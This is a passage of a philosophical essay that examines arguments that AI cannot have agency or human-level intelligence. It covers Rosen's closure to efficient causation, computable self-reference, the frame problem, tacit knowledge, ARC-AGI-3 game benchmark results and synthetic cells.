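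Rosen described this organisation with three maps, where a map is a rule that assigns an output to each input. H(X, Y) is a set of maps from X to Y. The biological readings are rough and based on those that Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) suggest in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*.

| Map | What it does | Rough biological reading |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism, f: A → B | Turns raw materials into products | Enzymes and the membrane turn nutrients and energy into the cell's network of chemical reactions |
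| Repair, Φ: B → H(A, B) | Turns products into a metabolism | The cell uses what it has made to replace its enzymes |
| Replication, β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)) | Takes the metabolism back to the repair map | The cell renews whatever makes its enzymes |

Repair produces metabolism, and replication produces repair. Replication then seems to need a fourth map to produce it, the fourth needs a fifth, and so on. Rosen avoided this regress by getting the replication map β from B, which the system already makes. Any repair map Φ turns a particular product b in B into some metabolism, Φ(b). If different repair maps always turn b into different metabolisms, then b and the metabolism f together determine the repair map. So b provides a way back from f to Φ, which is what replication has to do.

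In the shorthand that Mossio and colleagues use, the whole system is

f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f, B(f) = Φ

Only the raw materials, A, come from outside. Rosen called this "closure to efficient causation" and considered it the defining property of life. The third equation is the least convincing as biology. Mossio and colleagues point out that a cell needs enzymes to make nucleic acids such as DNA, but does not make them out of enzymes.

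### Where computation is supposed to fail

To specify f we need Φ, to specify Φ we need B, and to specify B we need f again. Rosen argued that no program could reproduce this circle. He held that if a system has a computable model, we can separate its parts, so a component that does two jobs must appear in the model as two components. His proof uses a slightly different diagram, in which f makes both B and Φ. Once we split f in two, something has to make the second half. That maker also has two jobs, so we have to split it too, and so on without end. A program that followed this regress would never finish. Rosen counted a process as simulable only if some Turing machine computes its result and then halts, so he concluded that closure is not simulable.

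A. H. Louie, who studied under Rosen, defends this conclusion by arguing that closure is "impredicative". A definition is impredicative if it picks something out by referring to a collection that contains it. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example, since the people exist before the definition does. Louie argues that the maps in an organism contain one another in a cycle, so each depends on a whole that it helps to define. He and Rosen hold that no algorithm can build such a thing, presumably because an algorithm must start from parts that are already defined.

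Chu and Ho criticised Rosen's proof in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006). They found some of his central notions ill defined and concluded that the proof is wrong. Louie declared their argument "null and void", and they answered him in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). Their *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007) identifies two crucial assumptions in the proof. One is that, for mechanisms, analytic modelling is the inverse of synthetic modelling. Roughly, this means that building a system up from components is the same process as taking it apart by observing it, but in reverse. That is plausible for a clock, but Rosen needs it to hold for every machine because he wants to distinguish organisms from all machines.

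Chu and Ho left the question open. They wrote that nobody had yet produced a convincing living system inside a computer, and that nobody had a hard argument that life cannot be modelled as a computation.

### Programs that refer to themselves

Circular definitions are often less troublesome than they look. It may seem that no program could contain its own complete text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. But a program can produce its text without storing all of it. The same trick works in English:

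Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out exactly the instruction they were given. In the programming language Python, a program that does the same thing takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name s. The second prints that text with a quoted copy of it in place of %r. The symbol \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single percent sign. The output is the program itself, character for character. The program uses the stored text twice, once as a pattern and once as the material that fills the pattern. A cell also uses its DNA in two ways, reading the sequence to make proteins and copying it when the cell divides.

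In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that something like this is always possible. His recursion theorem guarantees that for every computable procedure F, which takes the text of a program and an input x, there is a program p such that

p(x) = F(p, x) for every x

The p on the right is p's own text. If F never gives an answer for some input, neither does p. For example, if F counts the characters in a program's text and adds x, the theorem guarantees that some program adds its own length to any number it receives. A version for several programs allows each to use the others' texts, so there can be three programs where the first writes the second, the second writes the third, and the third writes the first.

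Kleene's theorem shows that a circle of mutual reference, which Rosen's argument started from, does not prevent computation. It does not mean that a program can keep itself going, and the two-line program above would not detect the loss if someone deleted half of it.

### A computable version of closure

Mossio and colleagues found a computable solution to Rosen's own equations. They used the lambda calculus, a system that Alonzo Church invented, which can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Everything in it is a function, and any function can take any other as its input, including itself. This suits Rosen's maps, because B has to be both something that metabolism makes and something that makes Φ. If fA means "f applied to A", the equations become fA = B, ΦB = f and Bf = Φ. The solution then takes five steps:

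1. Put Bf in place of Φ in the second equation, which gives f = (Bf)B.
2. Put fA in place of B, which gives f = ((fA)f)(fA).
3. Let G be the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation is now f = Gf, so we need a function that G leaves unchanged.
4. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that finds such a function for any G, because YG = G(YG).
5. So f = YG, B = fA and Φ = Bf.

This makes f a finite expression that a computer can run. The regress that worried Rosen becomes a loop, which the computer can repeat without anyone writing out infinitely many steps in advance.

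The solution is less impressive as a model of a cell. To find out what YG does, the computer first has to work out YG, so it runs forever without producing anything. A solution that halts is easy to find. Let I be the program that returns whatever it receives, and let A, f, Φ and B all be I. Then f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f and B(f) = Φ, because each equation just means that I applied to I gives I. This shows that Rosen's equations can have a computable solution, but nobody would call the program alive, so satisfying the equations takes much less than being an organism does. Mossio and colleagues accept that their own solution only proves that solutions exist. They say the real challenge is to write three programs that do something recognisable as metabolism, repair and replication.

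Rosen's defenders could insist on his requirement that the computation halt. Mossio and colleagues agree that his proof may be formally correct if "computable" covers only programs that always halt. But this definition is unusually narrow and would exclude the universal Turing machine, which runs forever whenever the program it simulates does. Halting also seems a strange requirement for a model of life, since a cell does not work towards a final answer and then stop.

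They reply to Louie that closure is circular but not impredicative, because Rosen defines the maps in terms of one another and not in terms of a collection that contains them. They also argue that impredicative definitions can be computable. For example, the formal language System F defines types of data by referring to all types, including the one being defined, and every program in it halts. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had defended Rosen on the same grounds as Louie, had accepted by 2008 that impredicativity does not rule out computability.

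Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) report in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that everyone accepted closure itself, the idea that an organism must make the catalysts it needs. The dispute was over Rosen's further claim that an organism therefore cannot have simulable models. Most of that argument was mathematical and hard to follow, and there was also confusion about how Rosen had arrived at the idea of closure.

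Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument assumes we can model a living system without reference to time or to what it is made of. This is awkward for critics of AI who rely on Rosen, because many of them think that a program leaves out an organism's material and history. López-Díaz and Gershenson build on Rosen's work and try to add time to his account. They think closure can exist only as a process over time, because a cell's enzymes act, wear out and get replaced at different speeds. They add that experiments are needed to show that any physical system is organised that way, because a diagram of closure cannot show this by itself.

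### Jaeger's concession

Jaeger accepts that programs can capture the circular organisation of living things. He cites the work of Mossio and colleagues along with other "rewriting systems", in which operations can change the program's own rules. He is also convinced by Rosen's and Louie's arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. But he sets that technical debate aside and rests his case on embodiment, the way a cell's code and machinery produce each other.

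Jaeger adds that no current AI system is organised like this. However complicated a language model is, people fix its instructions and computing environment beforehand, whereas an organism keeps building the constraints that direct its own activity. This is a fair description of most language models, but it supports a conclusion only about current products. His concession suggests that engineers could write programs with a more circular organisation if they had a reason to.

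After this concession, a critic can no longer defend premise 2 by saying that no program could be organised like an organism. He has to say that the organisation counts only when it produces physical parts. Mossio and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that the reading head is the only efficient cause in a Turing machine, and that no computer we have built produces its own reading head by running a program. When three programs write one another in a circle, a single processor does all the writing, and none of the programs makes that processor. Mossio and colleagues therefore agree with Rosen that a computer cannot "authentically model" closure, although they think it can simulate closure.

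This is a real difference between a cell and a program, but Rosen's mathematics does not explain why it should matter for agency. Critics still need the argument that only something that makes itself has a stake in what happens to it.

### Brains as complex systems

Mossio and colleagues suspect that a full model of life may be uncomputable for a different reason. The inside of a cell is turbulent, and in turbulent systems tiny differences grow quickly, so a simulation that works in discrete steps can drift away from the real cell. They admit that nobody has a fully formal argument for this.

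Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, base a whole case against AGI on a similar idea. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their argument does not mention agency, so it would rule out human-level AI even if premise 1 were false:

1. AGI needs technology at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
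3. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but claim that mathematicians cannot use those laws to predict what a complex system will do. One reason is that its behaviour depends on much more than its last one or two states, as when the meaning of a remark depends on something said an hour earlier. Another is that averaging over time or space loses information that matters. They also deny that any set of examples could adequately prepare a machine for human conversation. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say it will not be possible to build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow.

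Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, rejects the second step. He says AI researchers don't need to recreate the brain, only to make something functionally equivalent to it. Two programs can sort the same list of names by different methods, and a machine might likewise do what a brain does in a different way. People also differ widely, and Rapaport notes that a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range, not match any particular person. This helps answer the possible objection that "what a brain does" is itself too complicated to specify.

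He also asks why the model would have to make exact predictions. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day next year, but their programs can produce realistic storms. A program could likewise behave as some person might, even if nobody could use it to predict what a particular person will do. The machine does not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers have never had.

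Rapaport's last objection is that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that AGI is impossible in practice with the mathematics we know. They had already answered that new methods would require a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. That may be a good reason for pessimism, but it is weaker than the case against perpetual motion, which rests on a well-tested law of physics. Rapaport also points out that one book on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic".

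Recent language models also count against parts of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that conversation machines are bound to fail. A model that passes for a person in a five-minute chat has not mastered language, but it has come much further than their argument suggests it would. Its developers did not build it by modelling a brain, so it gives some support to Rapaport's view that there are other ways to produce human abilities, though it does not show that any of them can produce those abilities in full.

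### Describing a system and being one

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands accept that much intelligent behaviour can be described computationally, but they distinguish this from being a computation. They warn against mistaking a formal description for what is physically there.

In one of their examples, from robotics, engineers used a search procedure modelled on evolution to design electronic circuits that steered a robot by sight. They ran the search directly on a chip with adjustable transistors and kept whatever worked. The resulting circuits were extremely compact, but they depended on physical peculiarities of that chip, including electrical effects that a circuit diagram normally leaves out. When the engineers moved a circuit to another chip, or even to another part of the same chip, it worked much less well. They also tried to write an equivalent algorithm from a detailed analysis of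 the circuit, but it failed to reproduce the behaviour.

This shows how a reasonable description of a system can leave out what makes it work, but not that the circuit did anything uncomputable. A more detailed simulation that included the effects the engineers had missed might have succeeded. Such omissions could be a problem for anyone who hopes to copy a brain from a map of its connections. They are less of a problem for Rapaport, because ordinary programs can also steer robots by sight. The task can therefore be done without the chip's peculiarities, even though that one solution relied on them.

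Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that if every mental process is computable, each state of an agent follows mechanically from earlier ones. No one could then decide anything, and our experience of agency would be false. They conjecture that organisms may exploit some non-algorithmic process in nature, perhaps related to the randomness of radioactive decay. Its influence would have to be small, because living things depend on regular processes to stay intact.

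Their argument assumes that deciding requires an open future, which compatibilists such as List deny or reinterpret. It also fits badly with their own distinction. If computability is only a fact about how we can model a system, then a computable model of a woman choosing a job does not show that she isn't choosing, any more than a computable model of a Watt governor shows that the governor is calculating.

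## Can an algorithm work out what matters?

If human-level intelligence depends on having a stake in what happens, some intellectual tasks must be impossible without that stake. The critics' main candidate is the problem of relevance, which means picking out the few features of a situation that matter. Jaeger and his allies claim that every organism solves this problem and that no algorithm can.

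### The frame problem

AI researchers first met a narrower problem in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking for a way to describe actions in logic so that a program could prove in advance what a plan would achieve. Suppose a program has a rule that painting a box makes it red. It can't deduce that the box is still in the same room afterwards, or that the door is still shut, without further rules stating that painting doesn't move boxes or open doors. Nearly every action leaves nearly everything unchanged, so with 100 actions and 1,000 facts a programmer might need close to 100,000 such rules. The original frame problem was how to express all this compactly, and logicians have since found workable ways to do so.

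Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the problem of working out what is relevant. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plan before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and is still listing irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

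A person in that room would not consider the colour of the walls at all. It is hard to say how she leaves it out without first considering it, and the difficulty seems to lead to a regress:

1. To act in time, a system must limit its search to what is relevant.
2. To limit the search, it must find out what is relevant.
3. Finding that out is another search, with at least as many features to go through.
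4. The system must limit that search too, and so on.

### Small and large worlds

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction between small worlds, where every state and option is specified in advance, and situations where they are not. In his example of a small world, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three possible actions give six outcomes, which the cook can compare. In a real kitchen, the phone may also ring, or a guest may mention an allergy. Savage thought it would be absurd to plan even a picnic by listing every possibility, so his theory of rational choice applies only to small worlds.

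*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to separate organisms from algorithms. Organisms live in a large world and must keep turning vague difficulties into definite problems. An algorithm is confined to a small world by definition, because people fix its symbols and operations before it runs. It can search for a route from a starting state to a goal, but only after someone has framed the problem that way.

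Programs can use rules of thumb to avoid searching everything. Jaeger and colleagues object that a rule of thumb works only for certain tasks, so the program must first recognise what sort of task it faces, which requires it to already be able to tell which cues are relevant. In their view, giving the program several ways of framing a problem, and rules for choosing among them, only gives it one larger frame. They add that relevant features have nothing in common across all situations. They conclude that nobody can fully formalise relevance, so organisms must deal with it by some process that is not an algorithm.

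The regress is a serious objection to a program that can ignore something only after finding a reason to ignore it. But it would stop people too if they worked that way. Something in a person must pick out features without searching first, and a program can do the same. A thermostat ignores the colour of the walls because it cannot detect colour. When a language model calculates what text comes next, it uses numbers set in training to give each earlier fragment a weight. This takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, and no earlier search decides which fragments to weigh, so there is no regress, though the weights may be bad.

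The lack of a common feature doesn't rule out an algorithm either. Nobody can write down a definition that fits every photograph of a cat and nothing else. Programs that learn from examples still recognise cats very well, because the programmer only has to formalise the learning procedure.

Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a learning program still depends on a target that people chose. That is true, but it changes the question from how a system finds what is relevant to why anything matters to it. They describe relevance as depending on an agent's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders those goals, and by that standard a goal set by someone else also makes things relevant. A night manager at a warehouse has to notice that a flooded road matters and that the colour of the lorries doesn't, even though the company set the goal. An AI agent looking for one fault among ten thousand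 files has a similar task. So their claim that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance seems wrong.

Their example of the bacterium raises another problem. They say its responses are evolved habits with few alternatives and very little flexibility, yet count this as basic relevance realisation. But a short program could reproduce those habits. So even if sugar matters to the bacterium in a way that it can't matter to a program, the bacterium is no better than the program at finding what is relevant.

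John Vervaeke, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier proposed with others that people realise relevance by balancing opposing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues keep this idea but consider the earlier version too computational, and object that it takes an agent's goals for granted. This objection is again about where goals come from. It doesn't settle whether an algorithm could balance the strategies well once it had a goal.

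A blog review of their paper, also called *Naturalizing relevance realization*, offers a different computational reply. It argues that Jaeger and his co-authors define computation too narrowly, as sequential machines following fixed rules. It suggests that the regress and the circularity disappear if rules can change and many machines can run at once and communicate. But ordinary computers can already run programs that change their own rules, and can imitate many machines running together, so this part of the reply doesn't need a new kind of computation. The review also concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning it does something beyond the power of any Turing machine. That would support the critics' conclusion about AI, which runs on ordinary computers. The review supports the idea with mathematical models, but doesn't describe any organism solving a problem that a Turing machine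 could not.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have a more concrete argument, about what they call affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation offers an agent. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on what else is around and what someone wants to do.
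2. The uses have no natural order, so no procedure can go from each one to the next.
3. No use follows logically from another. That a screwdriver opens tins does not imply that it can spear fish.
4. So no algorithm can list all the uses in advance.
5. So no algorithm can find new uses as organisms do.

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth does not follow from them. According to step 4, every list of uses leaves out at least one. Step 5 requires that for every program there is a use that the program cannot find and organisms can. No list contains every product of two whole numbers, for example, yet a child who knows long multiplication can work out any of them.

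Roli and his co-authors could reply that, unlike multiplication, the uses of a screwdriver follow no rule. They are right that no rule leads from one use to the next, but a program can start instead from the goal and the properties of the objects at hand. To open a tin of paint, one needs something thin enough to go under the lid, stiff enough not to bend and long enough to act as a lever. A screwdriver will do, and so will the handle of a strong spoon, even if nobody has listed "opening paint" among the uses of spoons.

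The critics can then ask where the list of properties came from. If the programmer included thinness, stiffness and length but forgot that metal conducts electricity, the program will never use the screwdriver to complete a circuit. This is a good objection to a program with a fixed list of properties. It is weaker against one that learns from images and text, because a fixed set of inputs, such as pixels or letters, doesn't limit the program to a fixed set of properties. People's eyes also have a fixed set of light-sensitive cells, and this doesn't limit them to noticing a fixed list of things.

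People also overlook possible uses of objects. In experiments that Karl Duncker published in the 1930s and 1940s, participants had to attach a candle to a door or wall using materials that included small boxes. The solution was to use a box as a shelf, and people were much less likely to think of it when the boxes were holding something. A machine at human level would only need to find new uses about as well as people do.

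Early evidence on language models was mixed. In 2023 Yufei Tian and colleagues released MacGyver, a set of more than 1,600 practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The language models they tested attempted a wide range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. That year, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas were rated higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat theirs.

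Those models are now several generations old, and neither experiment is a clean test of the screwdriver argument. A chatbot that suggests sealing a letter with a candle may only be repeating what somebody wrote, so success does not prove that it can discover a use. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the models had to predict what the objects would do without trying them out.

### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

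The computer scientist Peter Denning argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that people cannot list much of what they know because they cannot put it into words. He calls this "tacit knowledge" and includes common sense, dealings with other people, feelings, practical skills and culture. A machine can process only what someone has encoded in a physical form it can recognise. Nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge, so Denning concludes that machines will not acquire it. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, outlines the argument.

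Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to compile common sense as a database of facts. After forty years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says were still not enough to make expert systems into experts. He also mentions a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how she plays so well.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down all of common sense as statements. But the violinist didn't learn from a complete description either. She learned by listening, practising and being corrected. A machine can also learn without a complete description. For example, nobody told AlphaZero how to judge a chess position, and its developers could not have put its judgement into words.

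Denning accepts something very close to this. He expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people will not be able to understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody encoded for it, and his argument must be that this knowledge will differ too much from ours for the machine to perform as well as we do. That is possible, since a machine without a human body misses much of what shapes human skill. But this is a prediction about performance, and the difficulty of writing knowledge down does not settle whether it is correct. Denning also says that a robot could not grasp how a musician feels, but this is an argument about consciousness, and a robot might play well without being conscious.

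### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a more direct test of whether a program can work out what matters. The test consists of 135 simple video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells her what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that add new rules and combine them with earlier ones.

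The designers paid members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted between seven and eight minutes. The designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level at the first attempt. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person solves all of them.

The score rewards a player for learning quickly. For each completed level it is

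S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the program took, and h is the number a typical successful human player needed. A program that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The final score is an average over all the games and cannot exceed 100%.

A program's score also depends heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the game. In ARC Prize's minimal setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's preferred setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older material when there is too much of it.

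| Date in 2026 | Model | Minimal setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The first score comes from the foundation's paper. The July scores come from two articles by The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the December score in *ARC Prize 2026*, along with a score of 72.56% for the best entry in a separate competition on these games.

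TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different setups. Many reports made that comparison, including one of TNW's own. Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as it had OpenAI's setup. But the difference in setup matters more for comparing companies' models than for judging what algorithms can do, because a model and its harness together are still an algorithm. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would presumably also play worse.

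It would be different if the harness contained somebody's knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying some of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had already worked out some of what mattered. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, objects to such harnesses but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark.

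Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. Searching had been the best approach available in 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that kept track of every state it had visited and clearly beat the language models of the time. ARC Prize also watched Astra play when it was allowed to write its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. This looks very much like finding out, step by step, which features of an unfamiliar situation matter.

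People still set the goal, because the standard instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. *ARC-AGI-3* says that an agent must decide what to aim for using "its own intrinsic drive" and cues from the game, but with those instructions it only has to discover what counts as winning. The scores therefore don't show whether Astra has intrinsic goals, but they do suggest that a system can work out what is relevant without them.

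### Is every test a small world?

The critics can answer that these games are small worlds. The designers fixed the grid, the colours, the controls and the winning conditions, so the player's problem was well defined from the start. ARC Prize says that the games have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

This answer limits what the scores show, but it uses "specified in advance" to mean both known to the designers and known to the player. Astra didn't know the rules. A single frame has about 10^4932 possible combinations of colours, and nothing in the instructions identifies the patterns that matter. People who played the games also had to work out what was relevant, although the designers had specified everything. If a specification they couldn't see didn't remove that problem for them, it doesn't remove it for a program either.

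A better objection is that the models may have practised on similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of puzzle, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did. If later models also failed whenever a situation stopped resembling their training, that would support the claim that people had framed the problems for them.

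A fair test of the claim that algorithms cannot find what matters in a large world would use real situations instead of games. Researchers could send a robot and a number of people, separately, into houses they had never seen, each with a problem nobody had described to them. In one house, water might be coming through the ceiling while the stopcock is stuck and the owner's note about it is out of date. In another, a smoke alarm might keep sounding because a bird has nested in the vent. The researchers would have to choose the houses after the robot's training had ended, and nobody could tell it what to look at. If the robot did about as well as the people in hundreds of such houses, the claim would be very hard to maintain. A single failure would show little, since people also make mistakes such as misreading a note.

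Jaeger and colleagues could discount even this result, because they allow that an algorithm may mimic relevance realisation and claim only that it can never capture the whole process. But they also call the hope of building algorithms that think and act like human beings "a pipe dream", which sounds like a prediction that such a robot would fail. The test could refute that prediction. If they instead called any success mimicry, they could still deny that the robot is an agent, but they could no longer use the problem of relevance to defend premise 1, because the robot would be doing what was supposed to require agency.

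## What counts as "artificial"?

Even if no algorithm can work out what matters in an unfamiliar house, people might one day build something that can do so without running an algorithm. The agency argument rules this out with premise 3, that artificial intelligence is computation. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "artificial" means.

In 1988 the philosopher Robert Sokolowski compared artificial light with artificial flowers. Light from a lamp is real light, although people produce it, but artificial flowers are paper or silk and aren't flowers. So "artificial" sometimes means only that people made a thing, and sometimes that the thing is an imitation. John Haugeland had drawn a similar contrast between simulated and synthetic diamonds. A simulated diamond might be cut glass, whereas a synthetic diamond has the same carbon crystal as a mined one. He thought "synthetic intelligence"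 might be a better name for what AI researchers wanted to make, because their goal was real intelligence.

Engineers today usually mean something narrower than either philosopher did. To them, an artificial intelligence is a program that runs on a digital computer.

On this narrow meaning, premise 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion is that no program can have human-level intelligence. That would still be remarkable, because nearly all current research consists of writing and training programs.

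If "artificial" means "imitation", the agency argument is unnecessary. No artificial intelligence would be intelligent, just as no silk rose is a rose, but we would learn nothing about what machines can do. Jaeger wants to rename the whole field "algorithmic mimicry", which builds this meaning into the name. The new name is reasonable if his arguments that programs only mimic intelligence succeed, but it can't support those arguments.

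If "artificial" means "made by people," premise 3 is the claim that people can make an intelligence only by computation. That definition is too broad, because parents make babies, and babies are not artificial. An artificial thing must also owe a good deal to someone's design, though how much can vary. Even with that restriction, the critics have given no reason to think that every intelligence people could design would be a program.

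The biological argument rules out agency in programs, but not in everything that people might build. Suppose chemists assembled an exact copy of a pond bacterium, molecule by molecule. It would swim towards sugar, repair its membrane and divide. If an organism's goals are its own because they arise from its self-production, then this bacterium's goals are its own too, even though chemists built it.

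### Jaeger's laboratory prediction

Jaeger agrees. He predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory, though he doubts it can be done at all. Based on his case against programs, such a creation would have to meet three conditions: it would have to produce itself and so have intrinsic goals, its code and machinery would have to produce each other, and it would have to live in a large world. He thinks engineers would need a new kind of architecture and far more adaptable materials than they have now.

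"Biological" can include systems that aren't made of carbon and water. In his February 2026 talk *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger allows that life and minds might exist in utterly alien chemistries. He says living matter differs from other matter in how it is organised, not what it is made of, but he thinks today's metals and silicates are too rigid to be organised that way.

### Cells built from scratch

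Chemists have come closest to Jaeger's conditions with very simple things. Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025), in *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, describe hollow spheres, or vesicles, that multiply without any of the molecules of life. The process has four steps:

1. Green light sets off a reaction that attaches small molecules to a polymer, giving it a tail that repels water.
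2. These polymers gather into vesicles about one or two thousandths of a millimetre across.
3. The reaction continues inside each vesicle. The tails lengthen, the membrane thickens, and the crowding squeezes some of the shorter polymers out.
4. The expelled polymers go on growing and gather into new vesicles, which repeat the process while light and raw materials last.

To check that the new vesicles came from the old ones, the researchers passed the mixture through a fine filter. The vesicles the filter caught multiplied under twelve hours of pulsed light. The liquid that passed through contained loose polymers but formed no vesicles. Because polymers vary in length, the new vesicles differ somewhat from their parents. Katla and colleagues call this a loose form of heritable variation.

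The vesicles make material for their own membranes, but they lack closure because they don't make the catalyst for the reaction. They also have no code, so nothing in them corresponds to the way a cell's genes and enzymes produce each other.

In July 2026 Kate Adamala and her team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which does have a code. They assembled it from nonliving components, including a genome. Hunt (2026), in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, reports that it feeds, grows and replicates for about five generations of roughly twelve hours each, though the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Adamala calls it "an incredibly wimpy organism". According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026), it is not alive by any definition, because it needs constant deliveries of food and ribosomes.

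SpudCell's need for ribosomes is an objection, but its need for food is not, since every organism has to eat. Ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, and a living cell uses them to make the proteins for new ribosomes. SpudCell cannot do this, so it does not complete the circle between code and machinery that Jaeger describes.

Other chemists have made droplets that have no genes but can perish, as living things can. In *Elucidating the Reciprocal Interplay between Supramolecular Polymer Cytoskeletons and Fuel-Dependent Synthetic Cells* (Bäumer, Kauling and colleagues, 2026), the droplets grow when they have chemical fuel and decay when they don't. Jaeger says that an algorithm cannot expend energy to persist. These droplets do need energy to persist, but so does a candle flame, and on his account that need is not enough for agency.

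López-Díaz and Gershenson say that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Such a cell could meet all three of Jaeger's conditions and still be no more intelligent than a bacterium. It could therefore show that people can make a genuine agent, but almost all the work of making a human-level one would remain.

### Neurons in a dish

A quicker way to get complicated living matter is to start with neurons that already exist. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida connected a culture of rat neurons to a flight simulator. The simulated aircraft drifted at random at first, but the network gradually learned to control its pitch and roll. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that cultures of human and mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Each culture received a predictable signal when it hit the ball and an unpredictable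 one when it missed, and its rallies grew longer within minutes. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the Australian company where Kagan works, began selling a device that keeps such cultures alive for up to six months.

Every neuron in the dish produces and maintains itself, so the parts meet Jaeger's conditions. It is much less clear that the whole culture does. Technicians or machines feed it and keep it warm, and hitting a simulated ball does nothing to keep it alive. A critic can say the game's goal belongs to the experimenters.

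Kagan and his colleagues think neurons tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable. If so, the experimenters used a preference the culture already had, as a dog trainer uses a dog's appetite. But this reading of the results is disputed, and preferring predictable signals is very different from choosing a research problem.

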